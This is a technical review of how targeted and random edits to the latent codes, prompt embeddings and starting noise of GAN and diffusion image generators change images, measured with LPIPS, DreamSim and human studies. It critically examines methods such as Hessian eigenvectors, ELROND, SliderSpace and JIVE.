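The two rows for StyleGAN2 faces describe the same generator, before and after it converts z into w. In terms of distance, the leading directions in z have about 8.5 times the effect of a random one, compared with about 1.8 times in w. An experiment that edits z could therefore report a much higher ratio of targeted to random effects than one that edits w, even if its directions were no more meaningful. Comparing such ratios across latent spaces requires the spectrum of each space.

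The unevenness seems to come from training. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, most of the GANs had flatter spectra and smaller top eigenvalues. In a trained BigGAN, successive layers tend to amplify the same directions, so the effects multiply. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025) describes similar unevenness in the starting noise of a diffusion model.

A direction that is sensitive at one latent code is usually sensitive at others, with an effect of a similar order of magnitude but not exactly the same size. Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors at one code, computed their α at another, and correlated these values with the second code's eigenvalues. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation was 0.93 in BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.90 in the w spaces of the StyleGAN models, and 0.62 to 0.73 in their z spaces. On a linear scale, which gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues,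 BigGAN's average was 0.66.

A large set of directions at the bottom of the spectrum barely changes the image, and Wang and Ponce call this set the null space. Adding a null vector to a useful direction makes the vector longer but leaves the edit looking the same. If a unit vector for "older" has three quarters of its squared length in the null space, removing that part and rescaling the rest to unit length doubles the vector's sensitivity and turns it by 60°, although both vectors make the face older in the same way. Two vectors can therefore produce the same edit even when the angle between them is large. Comparing edits at equal norm also penalizes a search method that leaves null components in its vectors.

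Wang and Ponce checked this on directions that Voynov and Babenko had found in a PGGAN with a different method. They kept only the components along the top 60 of the 512 eigenvectors, and the resulting edits looked very similar to the original ones.

### Does the choice of metric matter?

For small steps in these GANs, replacing LPIPS with another metric made little difference. Wang and Ponce recomputed H with mean squared pixel error and with SSIM at 100 codes in each of three GANs. The entries of the new matrices had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with those from LPIPS, and the eigenvalues had correlations of about 0.99. The generator's Jacobian apparently matters more here than the metric's. The overall scale did change, so eigenvalues from different metrics can't be compared directly.

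This result doesn't justify substituting pixel error for a perceptual metric. When eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, two metrics can correlate almost perfectly and still rank two similarly sensitive directions differently. For a GAN that generates sound, Wang and Ponce compared error measured on the raw waveform with error measured on the spectrogram, and the correlation between the resulting matrices was only 0.53.

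A latent direction can even be constructed to change an image greatly by one metric and very little by another. To get several plausible sharp versions of one blurry picture, Montanaro, Valsesia and Magli (2022), in *Exploring the Solution Space of Linear Inverse Problems with GAN Latent Geometry*, looked for edits that visibly change a 256 × 256 image but leave its 32 × 32 reduction almost unchanged. They computed one matrix H from LPIPS on the full image and another from squared pixel error on the reduced image. From a leading eigenvector of the LPIPS matrix, they subtracted its components along the leading eigenvectors of the pixel-error matrix. In their example of a dog, the unmodified directions changed the reduced image by 0.024 to 0.045, above their limit of 0.01. The modified directions changed it by only 0.0029 to 0.0048, but still turned the coat from pale yellow to white and changed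 the shape of the ears.

A search guided by a similarity metric can exploit the metric's flaws. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to StyleGAN images that would change a classifier's answer, for example from cat to dog. They compared several search methods using LPIPS and R-LPIPS, a version designed to resist adversarial perturbations. On LPIPS, a method that penalizes pixel distance scored 0.85 and one that follows a pulled-back pixel metric scored 0.61, so the second apparently stayed much closer to the original. On R-LPIPS they scored 0.67 and 0.68, and the second method's advantage disappeared.

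Zaher and colleagues also traced gradual transitions between pairs of images under different pulled-back metrics. Pixel error produced incoherent blends of the two images. Features from a standard classifier did better, although some transitions still faded or jumped. Transitions looked smoothest with features from a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Wang and Ponce found that different metrics nearly agree for small steps, but evidently they can still give different results when an optimizer follows them across a long path.

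### Perceptual path length

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN and perceptual path length, which applies a learned metric to small latent steps. The researchers were interested in what happens as a latent code moves gradually between two random codes. In some generators, the images along the way contain features that neither endpoint has, which suggests that the latent space mixes several attributes.

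To compute perceptual path length in w, Karras and colleagues pick two random codes, w₁ and w₂, and a random point on the line between them. They generate one image at that point and another a fraction ε = 0.0001 of the way further along the line, then divide the LPIPS distance between the two images by ε², because LPIPS is quadratic for small steps. The perceptual path length is the average over 100,000 such samples. In z they follow an arc instead of a straight line, and for faces they crop out the background.

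Perceptual path length has a simple relation to α. A step in w adds the vector ε(w₂ − w₁), so by the approximation above

LPIPS / ε² ≈ α × ‖w₂ − w₁‖²

where α is measured along the line. Perceptual path length therefore combines the squared sensitivity with the distance between typical codes. If every w were twice as long and the generator half as sensitive, the path length would stay the same. That makes it useful for comparing generators whose latent codes differ in size, but it isn't a sensitivity per unit of norm.

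Karras and colleagues measured a path length of 412.0 in z for a traditional generator trained on faces and 234.0 in w for the final StyleGAN. Measuring only at the ends of each path lowered StyleGAN's figure to 195.9 but barely changed the traditional generator's. They had expected this because a straight line between two valid codes in w can pass through regions that the network never produces from any z. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) also computes path length, but it adds up LPIPS over equal steps along the whole path instead of sampling random points.

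*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), the StyleGAN2 paper, added a related penalty to training so that a step of fixed size in w would change the image by a fixed amount, whatever the starting point and direction. The spectrum of w in StyleGAN2 is still uneven. Wang and Ponce suggest that the penalty is weak because it relies on random directions, whose α varies little even when the eigenvalues differ enormously. A generator can keep the penalty fairly low and still have a few dominant directions.

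### What people saw

LPIPS could register changes that no viewer notices, so Wang and Ponce tested their directions on 185 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used four GANs and three kinds of direction: the top ten eigenvectors, the bottom ten, and random vectors orthogonal to the top 15. In each trial, participants saw five random images edited along the same direction, said whether they could see a change, and estimated its size. They also described what the changes had in common, and rated how similar the five changes were and how hard they were to describe.

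| Direction | Saw a change (%) | Estimated size (0–100) | Similarity across images (1–9) | Difficulty of describing (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvectors | 93.5 | 70.3 | 6.72 | 4.91 |
| Random, orthogonal to the top | 89.8 | 66.8 | 6.42 | 4.82 |
| Bottom eigenvectors | 48.5 | 61.5 | 6.12 | 5.69 |

Wang and Ponce took steps 5 to 10 times smaller along the top eigenvectors than along the other directions, so the nearly equal values for top and random directions in the first column don't compare edits of equal norm. Participants still rated the top changes as slightly larger, so the generators were probably at least 5 to 10 times as sensitive along the top directions. At equal norms, the gap in what people noticed would presumably have been wider. The random directions also excluded the top 15 eigenvectors, which made them weaker than fully random directions would have been.

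The size ratings are a rough measure. People who noticed a change along a bottom eigenvector rated it 61.5 on average, only slightly lower than the others, although about half the responses reported no change. Some people who reported a change may have been guessing, since the study describes no trials with identical images. Each participant answered about ten trials, so a test that treats every answer as independent may overstate the certainty of the small differences in the last three columns.

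Participants found the random changes about as easy to describe as the top ones (a difference of 0.09 points, P = 0.5, not statistically significant). High sensitivity therefore doesn't imply a clearer meaning, at least once the random step is long enough to see. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021) relies on people's ability to describe such changes. Its directions were not chosen for any particular concept, but viewers described them with enough recurring terms to build a vocabulary of visual concepts.

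Meaningful directions tend to be sensitive ones. Wang and Ponce examined directions in BigGAN that Peebles and colleagues had found in 2020 with another method. All but one of the directions reported as interpretable had more than 95 percent of their squared length within the span of the top ten eigenvectors, compared with an average of about 10 percent for those Peebles and colleagues had not found interpretable. This difference is partly unavoidable, because people can't interpret a direction that has no visible effect on the image.

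A direction that causes a large LPIPS change does not necessarily produce a meaningful edit. In *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2021) used the same LPIPS calculation to find influential changes to a generator's weights instead of its latent code. They computed the top 64 eigenvectors for each layer, which reduced millions of possible directions to a short list. They then looked through the resulting images by hand and kept the directions that gave realistic, interpretable edits.

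### When the edit is too large

The formula δᵀHδ describes the image's response at the starting code. It implies that the squared distance grows with the square of the edit's strength, which can't continue indefinitely because both LPIPS and cosine distance have a maximum. The response can depart from the formula long before the distance reaches that maximum.

*Beyond Local Linearity* (Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski, 2026) measured such departures in image encoders, the kind of network that perceptual metrics use. The experiment added random perturbations of increasing size to an image's pixels and compared the actual squared change in the encoder's features with the local prediction. In every trained encoder, the two agreed for small perturbations. As the perturbations grew, the ratio of actual to predicted change rose, peaked and then fell. The experiment did not involve a generator,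 but it shows that the metric's own network can make the approximation fail even if the generator responds linearly.

Their derivation also suggests that averaging the squared distances after edits of strength +λ and −λ would reduce the error. The first correction to the squared distance is proportional to λ³, so it changes sign when the direction is reversed and cancels in the average. The remaining error, relative to the prediction, shrinks in proportion to λ².

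In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) moved StyleGAN2's w codes as far as 12 units along directions from GANSpace and a similar method. The faces deteriorated badly, which they attribute to the codes leaving the region that the network normally uses. The faces held up better when the direction was computed separately for each starting code, or when it was recomputed after every short step, which makes the path curved. In one example, a straight path meant to make a face older added only wrinkles before the image collapsed, while curved paths of the same length produced more varied signs of age.

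Choi and colleagues conclude that the w space is warped, because the leading directions at two distant codes can differ considerably. Wang and Ponce report high consistency, but they studied the Jacobian of the step from w to the image, while Choi and colleagues studied the Jacobian of the small network that turns z into w. The directions in which w codes tend to vary can therefore change from place to place even if the image responds to w fairly consistently.

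In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020), Voynov and Babenko measured how edits affect the realism of BigGAN images. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. FID was 10.2 without an edit, and between 10.4 and 11.8 after a shift of 3 along directions for lighting, zoom, vertical position and background removal. After a shift of 12, it ranged from 15.3 for lighting to 44.2 for vertical position. A large LPIPS distance from the original image at that strength may therefore partly reflect lost realism, by an amount that depends on the direction.

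*Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) reports boundaries in a diffusion model's latent space where the effect of a small step on the image changes abruptly. An H computed on one side of such a boundary can't predict the effect of an edit that crosses it.

While the quadratic approximation holds, dividing the LPIPS or DreamSim distance by the square of the edit strength gives about the same result at several strengths. The same check works for mean squared error, and the toy experiment of Skierś and colleagues from the first section fails it. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.6 should have multiplied the error by 36, but it multiplied it by only 6.2 for the extra directions and 4.3 for the random ones. Unless something besides the edit also changed the images, the response was already far from quadratic in that range. The comparison between the two kinds of direction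 at each strength is still valid, but neither result could have been predicted from the sensitivity at zero strength.

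## Edits to a prompt's embedding in SDXL, measured with DreamSim

The GAN experiments used LPIPS to measure edits to a latent code. Skierś and colleagues instead used DreamSim to measure edits to the embedding of one word in a prompt for SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model. Their method, ELROND, looks for directions in which changing that embedding changes the image. For five concepts, edits along these directions moved the image about three times as far in DreamSim distance as random edits of the same norm. This is the most direct use of DreamSim to compare targeted and random edits, but the paper omits some details needed to interpret the result.

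### How two pictures of a cat give a direction

To find directions, ELROND starts from the differences between images that a model generates from one prompt with different seeds. It is for users who don't yet know what the model can produce. A researcher can also find a direction for age by comparing how the model responds to "young person" and "old person", but that requires choosing the attribute in advance.

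Given two images generated from "A picture of a cat", ELROND computes how the embedding of "cat" would have to change to make the first image more like the second.

1. Encode the images as arrays of the kind that the diffusion model works on, z₁ and z₂.
2. Add noise to the first: z_t = αz₁ + σε, where ε is Gaussian noise, and α and σ set the proportions at noise level t.
3. Give the noisy array and the prompt to the model, which predicts the clean array. Call the prediction f(e), where e is the embedding of "cat".
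4. Compute the reconstruction loss L = ‖f(e) − z₂‖² and its gradient at e.

By the chain rule, the gradient is

g = 2Jᵀ(f(e) − z₂)

where J is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to e. A small step against the gradient moves the prediction toward the second image. Multiplying by Jᵀ also removes any difference that the word can't control. If changing the embedding of "cat" has no effect on the curtains, a difference in the curtains contributes nothing to g.

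Skierś and colleagues generated 10,000 images and computed 10,000 gradients for each concept. They used only the highest noise level, where the gradients were largest and the model relies most on the prompt. At this level, little of the first image is left in z_t. A model trained on squared error predicts the average of all the clean images that fit its input, so f(e) is close to an average picture of a cat, and g mostly reflects how the second image differs from that average. If J is also about the same for every pair, the covariance matrix of the gradients is roughly

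Cov(g) ≈ 4JᵀΣJ

where Σ is the covariance of the model's own cat images. This resembles the matrix H = JᵀJ from the GAN experiments, except that Σ gives more weight to the ways in which the model's cats usually vary. The leading directions should therefore change the image more than random ones almost by construction. The DreamSim comparison is still informative, because it measures finished images with a different metric, while the gradients come from squared error in a single noisy prediction.

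Skierś and colleagues also tested other losses on 200 image pairs. They edited the first image in each pair using the gradient of each loss, then measured its DreamSim distance to the second. The distance was 0.411 with squared error and 0.412 with a version that first aligned the two objects. Two losses that ignored spatial arrangement gave 0.444 and 0.453. The table omits the distance before editing, so these figures rank the losses but don't show how much closer any edit brought the first image to the second.

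### Separating the gradients into directions

A single gradient can mix several changes, such as orange fur and a sitting pose. Skierś and colleagues separate them in two ways. The first is principal component analysis (PCA) of the gradients. They keep a component if it explains at least 2.5 times as much of the variance as the average component. In SDXL-DMD, a distilled version of SDXL that samples in about four steps instead of fifty, this left between 65 directions (for dog) and 95 (for car) out of 2,048.

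The second method is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of 2,048 directions and reconstructs each gradient from at most 32 of them. This limit encourages each dictionary entry to stand for one specific change. Unlike principal components, the entries don't have to be perpendicular. The autoencoder used between 1,425 and 1,880 entries, depending on the concept.

The directions found by PCA depend little on which images are sampled. Skierś and colleagues computed the directions twice, from independent samples of 5,000 images and 25,000 gradients, and on average one set covered 93 percent of the space spanned by the other. However, the main experiments used only 10,000 gradients, while the paper recommends 30,000, based on its test for limiting the number of spurious directions. Any spurious directions would probably behave like random ones and lower the average effect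 of the discovered edits.

Skierś and colleagues also found more directions for the broader concept in all five pairs they tried. For example, they counted 95 for "car" and 78 for "sedan", and 65 for "dog" and 48 for "poodle".

### A toy model with known attributes

Because nobody knows the correct directions for "cat" in SDXL, Skierś and colleagues first tested ELROND on the small diffusion model from the opening section, which draws single geometric shapes in 64 × 64 pixel images. A short list of numbers specifies the shape and its attributes, and a linear map turns this list into an embedding of 64 numbers, so the true directions are known exactly.

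Each attribute number sets a range of possible values. At 0.5, a shape's size can fall almost anywhere, while near 0 or 1 it is nearly fixed. This imitates the difference between "a cat", which allows cats of every size, and "a big cat".

| Shape | Attributes that vary | Directions ELROND found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
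| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

Recall is the share of the true space that the discovered directions cover, and precision is the share of the discovered space that lies in the true space. The circle's low precision comes almost entirely from its two extra directions. With eight directions for six attributes, precision can't exceed 6/8, and multiplying the recall of 0.968 by 6/8 gives the reported 0.726.

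Skierś and colleagues compared those surplus directions with random vectors and found that the surplus directions produced 6.1 to 8.8 times as much squared pixel error. Pixel error is good enough for this test because the pictures contain no fur or grass for an edit to redraw, and because the test only measured whether the model responds to a direction at all. To determine what a direction means, they could refer to the known attributes. SDXL's images, however, are full of texture, and its true directions are unknown.

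### Discovered and random directions in SDXL

For each of five concepts, Skierś and colleagues generated 2,000 pairs of images, with and without an edit to the concept's embedding, and averaged the DreamSim distance within the pairs. The table adds the ratio of the two averages and each average converted to an angle.

| Concept | Distance, random | Distance, discovered | Ratio | Angle, random | Angle, discovered |
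|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.068 | 0.230 | 3.4 | 21° | 40° |
| Monster | 0.095 | 0.288 | 3.0 | 25° | 45° |
| Car | 0.085 | 0.249 | 2.9 | 24° | 41° |
| Dog | 0.073 | 0.223 | 3.1 | 22° | 39° |
| Person | 0.091 | 0.261 | 2.9 | 25° | 42° |

The discovered edits produce 2.9 to 3.4 times the DreamSim distance that the random edits do. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so the discovered edits rotate DreamSim's embedding only 1.7 to 1.9 times as far. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because an average over 2,000 independent pairs would have a standard error of only about 0.003 even if single distances had a standard deviation of 0.15.

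The paper does not state whether SDXL or SDXL-DMD generated these images, how strong the edits were, or what distribution the random vectors came from. The strength matters most, because a weak edit might show a much larger ratio and a very strong one might show hardly any difference, as in the invented example with strengths of 10 and 60. The distribution also matters, because a vector equally likely to point in any direction of the 2,048-dimensional space is a weaker control than one that resembles the natural variation among embeddings.

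A rough calculation suggests that the measured gap between discovered and random directions is smaller than a simple linear model would predict. If the random vectors point equally in all directions, and the image responds only to the 77 directions that PCA found for "cat" in SDXL-DMD, then a random vector has on average 77/2,048 of its squared length in the space spanned by those 77 directions. For small edits, a discovered direction should therefore produce about 27 times the DreamSim distance of a random one, or about five times the angle. The measured ratios for "cat" are 3.4 for distance and 1.9 for angle.

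This could have several causes. The image may respond to many directions that ELROND leaves out, or the discovered edits may be so large that the image's response has begun to level off. Even a small edit might make the model redraw fine details, which would add to both distances. Repeating the comparison at several smaller strengths would help separate these explanations, since leveling off should disappear as the edits shrink.

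### How large is a distance of 0.23?

Skierś and colleagues describe the changes from random edits as negligible. In Zhao and Simoncelli's texture test, the average distance between two crops of the same cloth was 0.078, about what a random edit produces here. The average for two crops of the same grass was 0.198, not much less than the 0.223 for a discovered edit to "dog". Redrawn texture could therefore account for much of the distance, although the example images show clearer changes than that.

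Another useful scale is the distance between two ordinary pictures from the same prompt. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and Bau, 2025) generated 100 images per prompt with different seeds and averaged the DreamSim distance over all pairs. For the prompt "Person", the average was 0.484 in SDXL and 0.347 in SDXL-DMD. For "Cute puppy", the averages were 0.233 and 0.199, respectively.

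On this scale, a discovered edit to "person" changes the image about 54 percent as much as a new seed would in SDXL, or 75 percent as much as one would in SDXL-DMD. For a random edit, the figures are 19 and 26 percent. How large the edits seem therefore depends on which model was used, and its name is missing. For "dog", the discovered edit's distance of 0.223 is about the same as the distance between two pictures of a cute puppy, but "dog" is a broader prompt, so two random images of a dog would probably be farther apart.

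Comparing an edit's DreamSim distance with that of a new seed gives a sense of the edit's size, but the two don't necessarily change the same things. A new seed can alter the pose, the background and the animal at once. An edit that turns a tabby into a Siamese and changes nothing else could have a smaller distance and still be more useful.

### DreamSim as a diversity score

The average distance between images from one prompt is also a common measure of diversity. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for text-to-image models, defines it for m images from each of n prompts as

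diversity = (1/n) Σ over prompts [ 2/(m(m − 1)) Σ over pairs D(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

where D is the DreamSim distance. The score is zero if every seed gives the same picture. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, though. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses the version of DreamSim built on DINO alone, and its scale runs the other way, with values near 0 for high diversity.

Skierś and colleagues use this kind of score to test whether ELROND can restore variety to SDXL-DMD. Distillation made the model faster but its pictures more alike. In Gandikota and Bau's test, the average distance over five prompts fell from 0.337 to 0.264. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in a FLUX model distilled with DMD2, the method behind SDXL-DMD. Another distillation method, MeanFlow, kept diversity nearly constant, so speed alone doesn't explain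 the loss.

To add variety, ELROND picks three discovered directions at random for each image and adds a combination of them to the concept's embedding. Its main competitor, *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025), generates about 5,000 images from a prompt, embeds them with CLIP and applies PCA to the embeddings. For each principal component v, it then trains a small low-rank adapter, called a slider, with the loss 1 − cos(Δφ, v), where Δφ is the shift in the image's CLIP embedding when the slider is on. Because a slider changes the generator's weights, it is not a latent edit and has no vector norm that a random control could match.

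DreamSim might favor SliderSpace, because SliderSpace defines its directions in CLIP's embedding and DreamSim contains a tuned copy of CLIP. Across 2,500 images per concept, Gandikota and colleagues found higher DreamSim diversity with SliderSpace than with plain SDXL-DMD. Each SliderSpace image had three of 32 sliders active, chosen at random. Skierś and colleagues report that ELROND scored higher than SliderSpace on this measure. They also compared the two methods at equal computing time, about 75 minutes on four graphics processors, which limited ELROND to about 2,500 gradients. In the table below, text match is the CLIP similarity between the images and the prompt.

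| Concept | Diversity, ELROND | Diversity, SliderSpace | Text match, ELROND | Text match, SliderSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.481 | 0.527 | 0.257 | 0.251 |
| Cat | 0.399 | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.276 |
| Dog | 0.515 | 0.512 | 0.265 | 0.269 |
| Monster | 0.594 | 0.526 | 0.247 | 0.256 |
| Person | 0.617 | 0.563 | 0.241 | 0.250 |

ELROND has higher diversity for four of the five concepts, though the difference for dogs is tiny. Skierś and colleagues call its text match comparable or better, but it is better only for cars, where ELROND is less diverse. For every concept, the method with more varied images matches the prompt less closely, so some of the extra DreamSim distance may come from images drifting away from the concept. However, the differences in text match are small, and an image of an unusual cat can match "A picture of a cat" less closely while still showing a cat.

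One discovered edit moves an image by 42 to 58 percent of the average distance between two ELROND images in this table, depending on the concept. The table's person images are more spread out, at 0.617, than those Gandikota and Bau measured for SDXL itself, at 0.484. If the two setups are comparable, ELROND has more than restored the original model's variety.

Skierś and colleagues checked the quality of this variety by measuring the FID between the steered images and 10,000 images from SDXL, where lower is better. For dogs, FID fell from 50.3 with plain SDXL-DMD to 25.1 with ELROND's autoencoder directions and 38.3 with SliderSpace. For monsters, ELROND lowered it only from 104.0 to 99.6, while SliderSpace raised it to 136.9. Using ELROND directions found in the full SDXL model lowered FID slightly further for every concept. ELROND also lowered FID for all five concepts on SDXL-Turbo, another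 distilled model.

ELROND also measures how much of SDXL's range the steered images covered (recall) and what share of the steered images fell within that range (precision). With the autoencoder directions, recall rose for every concept, from 0.21 to 0.61 for dogs. Precision fell for four of the five, from 0.14 to 0.11 for dogs. The steering therefore recovers many kinds of picture that SDXL-DMD had stopped making, but it also produces more pictures outside SDXL's range. DreamSim diversity can't distinguish between these two effects because both raise it.

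A diversity score can also be high without meaningful directions. Gandikota and Bau used SDXL for the first sampling step and SDXL-DMD for the rest. This raised the average distance from 0.264 to 0.350, slightly above SDXL's 0.337, without adding a vector to the prompt. The FID table for ELROND has no row for random vectors, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right directions.

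### Checking what changed

Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that a DreamSim distance doesn't identify what changed in an image. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for pictures of abstract concepts, calls one form of this problem "pseudo-diversity", in which images look different but all use the same visual metaphor. To detect it, the benchmark has a vision-language model describe the main idea of each image and then compares the descriptions.

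To address this problem, Skierś and colleagues had Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, rate image pairs from the diversity test, and had 40 people compare collages. Both checks concern the variety of the steered images. Neither compares a discovered edit with a random edit of the same norm, so they don't show what accounts for the distances of 0.230 and 0.068 for cats.

In the user study, each question showed two collages of the same concept, one made with ELROND's PCA directions and the other with SDXL, SDXL-DMD or SliderSpace. Participants chose which collage was more useful, which was more diverse and which was more creative. The study collected 764 comparisons, or about 255 for each competitor if they were split evenly. With that many, the margin of error for each competitor is about six percentage points, and somewhat more in practice, because the same people answered repeatedly and each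 method had only three collages per concept.

The instructions also asked participants to focus on the main object and ignore style and background, both of which affect DreamSim's distance. If an ELROND direction varied the room behind the cat, the DreamSim score would rise, but a participant following the instructions would not count that variation. The study is therefore a useful check on whether the concept itself varies, but not a direct test of DreamSim's accuracy.

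People find diversity hard to judge without knowing what should vary. If asked which set of cats is more diverse, they have to choose between breed, color and pose, even when they ignore the background. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) built pairs of image sets with a known answer and asked experts which set was more diverse. With four images in each set, the experts were right 30.0 percent of the time when the question didn't name an attribute and 82.5 percent when it did. With eight images, naming the attribute raised accuracy from 26.7 to 53.3 percent, and asking people to count the variants first raised it to 77.9 percent.

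Gandikota and colleagues report a similar study of SliderSpace, in which people judged its images more diverse than those of SDXL-DMD in 72.4 percent of comparisons and more diverse than those of full SDXL in 65.3 percent. The first result agrees with the DreamSim scores, which is some evidence that the metric captures a kind of variety that people notice. This agreement doesn't show whether DreamSim would rank two methods correctly when their scores are as close as 0.515 and 0.512.

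The space used to find directions may also affect what they mean. The preprint of *SliderSpace* (2025) tried defining sliders by the diffusion model's predicted image instead of that image's CLIP embedding, and the resulting sliders mostly controlled color, texture and shape, not meaning. ELROND also measures error in the diffusion model's own arrays, but it may avoid this problem because it converts the error into a change to one word's embedding, which can probably produce only some kinds of change. Its examples include dog breeds, car styles and poses, though they can't show how common such directions are.

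### Strength, inert directions and artifacts

The average distances also hide differences between directions. Skierś and colleagues show two kinds of failure. Some discovered directions barely change the picture when added. Others produce artifacts, such as invented textures or chaotic pixel variations, without changing any recognizable attribute.

Inert directions pull the average DreamSim distance toward that of the random control, while artifacts can raise it without adding a useful edit. An average of 0.230 for "cat" could mean that nearly every direction has a moderate effect, or that half the directions do no more than a random vector (0.068) and the other half average 0.392. Reporting the distance for each direction would show which is closer to the truth, and looking at the images with the largest distances would show how many are artifacts.

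An edit can also affect the wrong object. Each word's embedding contains information about the rest of the prompt, so a strong edit to "monster" can change the car beside it. DreamSim compares whole images, so its score would include the change to the car. To limit such changes when editing two objects at once, Skierś and colleagues skip the edit for the first five of 50 sampling steps, when the model determines most of the layout. This helps preserve the composition, but in their results strong edits to one object still affect others.

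Skierś and colleagues also varied the strength λ in a separate test, but the random comparison can't be matched to that sweep because it reports only one pair of averages per concept and no strength. For a principal component, which normally has length one, λ equals the norm of the edit. For an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary, this holds only if training or a later step rescales the entry to length one.

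### Even steps in the prompt, uneven steps in CLIP

Evenly spaced changes to a prompt's embedding don't produce an even progression in CLIP's embedding of the images. Skierś and colleagues generated 700 sequences of images by moving in a straight line between the embeddings of different concepts, then traced each sequence's path in CLIP's image embedding. On average, the straight-line distance between a path's two ends was only 17 percent of its length.

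The paper takes this as evidence that the paths are highly nonlinear. Along a smooth curve, each step points in nearly the same direction as the one before, so the cosine between them is close to 1. The measured average was −0.47, meaning that successive steps tended to reverse direction. If every image landed at a random spot around a fixed point, the expected value would be about −0.5, because an image that lands far to one side makes the path go out and then come back. The paths therefore look more like zigzags than smooth curves, with large differences between neighboring images on top of a weaker overall trend.

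This matters for DreamSim because CLIP and OpenCLIP supply 1,024 of the 1,792 numbers in its embedding. The experiment didn't measure DreamSim itself, whose tuned networks might respond more smoothly. The experiment's paths also ran from one concept to another, which is probably much farther than an edit that changes a cat's appearance but leaves it a cat. But if DreamSim distances jump in a similar way, the result for one seed at one strength could depend on which side of a jump it falls. Averaging over thousands of pairs, as Skierś and colleagues do, removes most of that risk. Even then, it isn't safe to use the quadratic formula for small edits to predict the distance at twice the strength.

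## Perturbing the starting noise of a diffusion model

Researchers can edit the starting noise as they would a word's embedding, but the matched random control is harder to interpret. Random pushes to the noise of FLUX.1-schnell had almost no effect in one study, while random directions ruined pictures of faces in another. The experiments differed in the length of the push, the sampling step at which it was added and how the method processed it, which can probably explain the disagreement.

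### How long the noise should be

The norm of the starting noise is close to 256 for FLUX.1-schnell at 512 × 512 pixels and close to 128 for Stable Diffusion. Each model is trained only on noise with about this norm. In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) varied the norm of the noise while keeping its direction fixed. Stable Diffusion's images got worse as the norm rose above or fell below 128, as measured by both FID and a classifier's accuracy at recognizing the subject.

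Averaging two noise vectors has a similar effect. Independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the point halfway between them has a norm of only about 128/√2, or 91. Samuel and colleagues recovered the noise vectors for pairs of photographs of the same kind of object and generated new images from points on the straight line between each pair of vectors. The classifier recognized the object in none of these images. Points on an arc, which keeps the norm roughly constant, gave 30 percent accuracy, and a path optimized to stay at likely norms gave 52 percent. The right norm is therefore necessary for a good picture but doesn't guarantee one.

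A perpendicular push of 12 raises a norm of 256 to about 256.3, which is less than half of the norm's standard deviation. But along any one direction, the component of ordinary noise has a standard deviation of only 1, so two seeds typically differ by about 1.4. A push of 12 along a direction to which the model is sensitive is far larger than that difference. A random push of 12 spreads over all 65,536 dimensions and typically adds only about 0.05 along the sensitive direction.

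### Why random pushes fade

*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) explains why most of a random push disappears during sampling. If ξ is a small change to the array, *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes its growth by

dξ/dt = [μ(t)J + ν(t)I] ξ

where J is the Jacobian of the model's prediction of the clean image and I is the identity matrix. The ν term shrinks the change equally in every direction. The μ term amplifies it only in directions to which the prediction responds. A random push has nearly all its length in the other directions, so it mostly shrinks.

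Experiments on small models fit this account. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) strengthened or weakened the starting noise of a face generator along selected eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. Changes along the top 50 or 200 eigenvectors altered the faces, while changes along the bottom 200 had almost no visible effect. In *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, changes along the most sensitive directions altered the shape of an airplane or the front of a car, and the effect was much smaller for directions ranked lower in sensitivity.

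### How JIVE finds sensitive directions

JIVE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, pushes the starting noise along the directions that move the output farthest. Differentiating through the whole sampler would be slow, so JIVE uses a one-step guess of the result instead. At time t, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished image, the network outputs a velocity u(x, t). The guess is

F(x) = x + (1 − t) u(x, t)

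JIVE needs the leading singular directions of F's Jacobian J, but J has more than four billion entries, so JIVE never computes the full matrix. Instead, it starts from a random vector w and multiplies it by JᵀJ, which takes a few passes through the network. This multiplies w's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's sensitivity. If one direction is ten times as sensitive as another, its component is multiplied by a factor 100 times as large. Repeating the multiplication brings the vector closer to the most sensitive directions. A version that uses less compute multiplies by J once.

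Zhang and colleagues measured how well a single multiplication works on FLUX.1-schnell. All the vectors in this table have the same norm.

| Direction | Share of squared length in the top four singular directions | Movement of the one-step guess, relative to a random push |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.006% | 1 |
| One multiplication by J | 7.2% | 30.8 |
| One multiplication by JᵀJ | 91.5% | 198.3 |

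The last figure implies that the sensitivity is extremely uneven. Since 198.3² is 60 percent of 65,536, the most sensitive direction accounts for at least 60 percent of the sum of all the squared sensitivities. The 198-fold ratio is a linear estimate for the one-step guess in FLUX's internal array, so people wouldn't necessarily see 198 times as much change in the finished picture.
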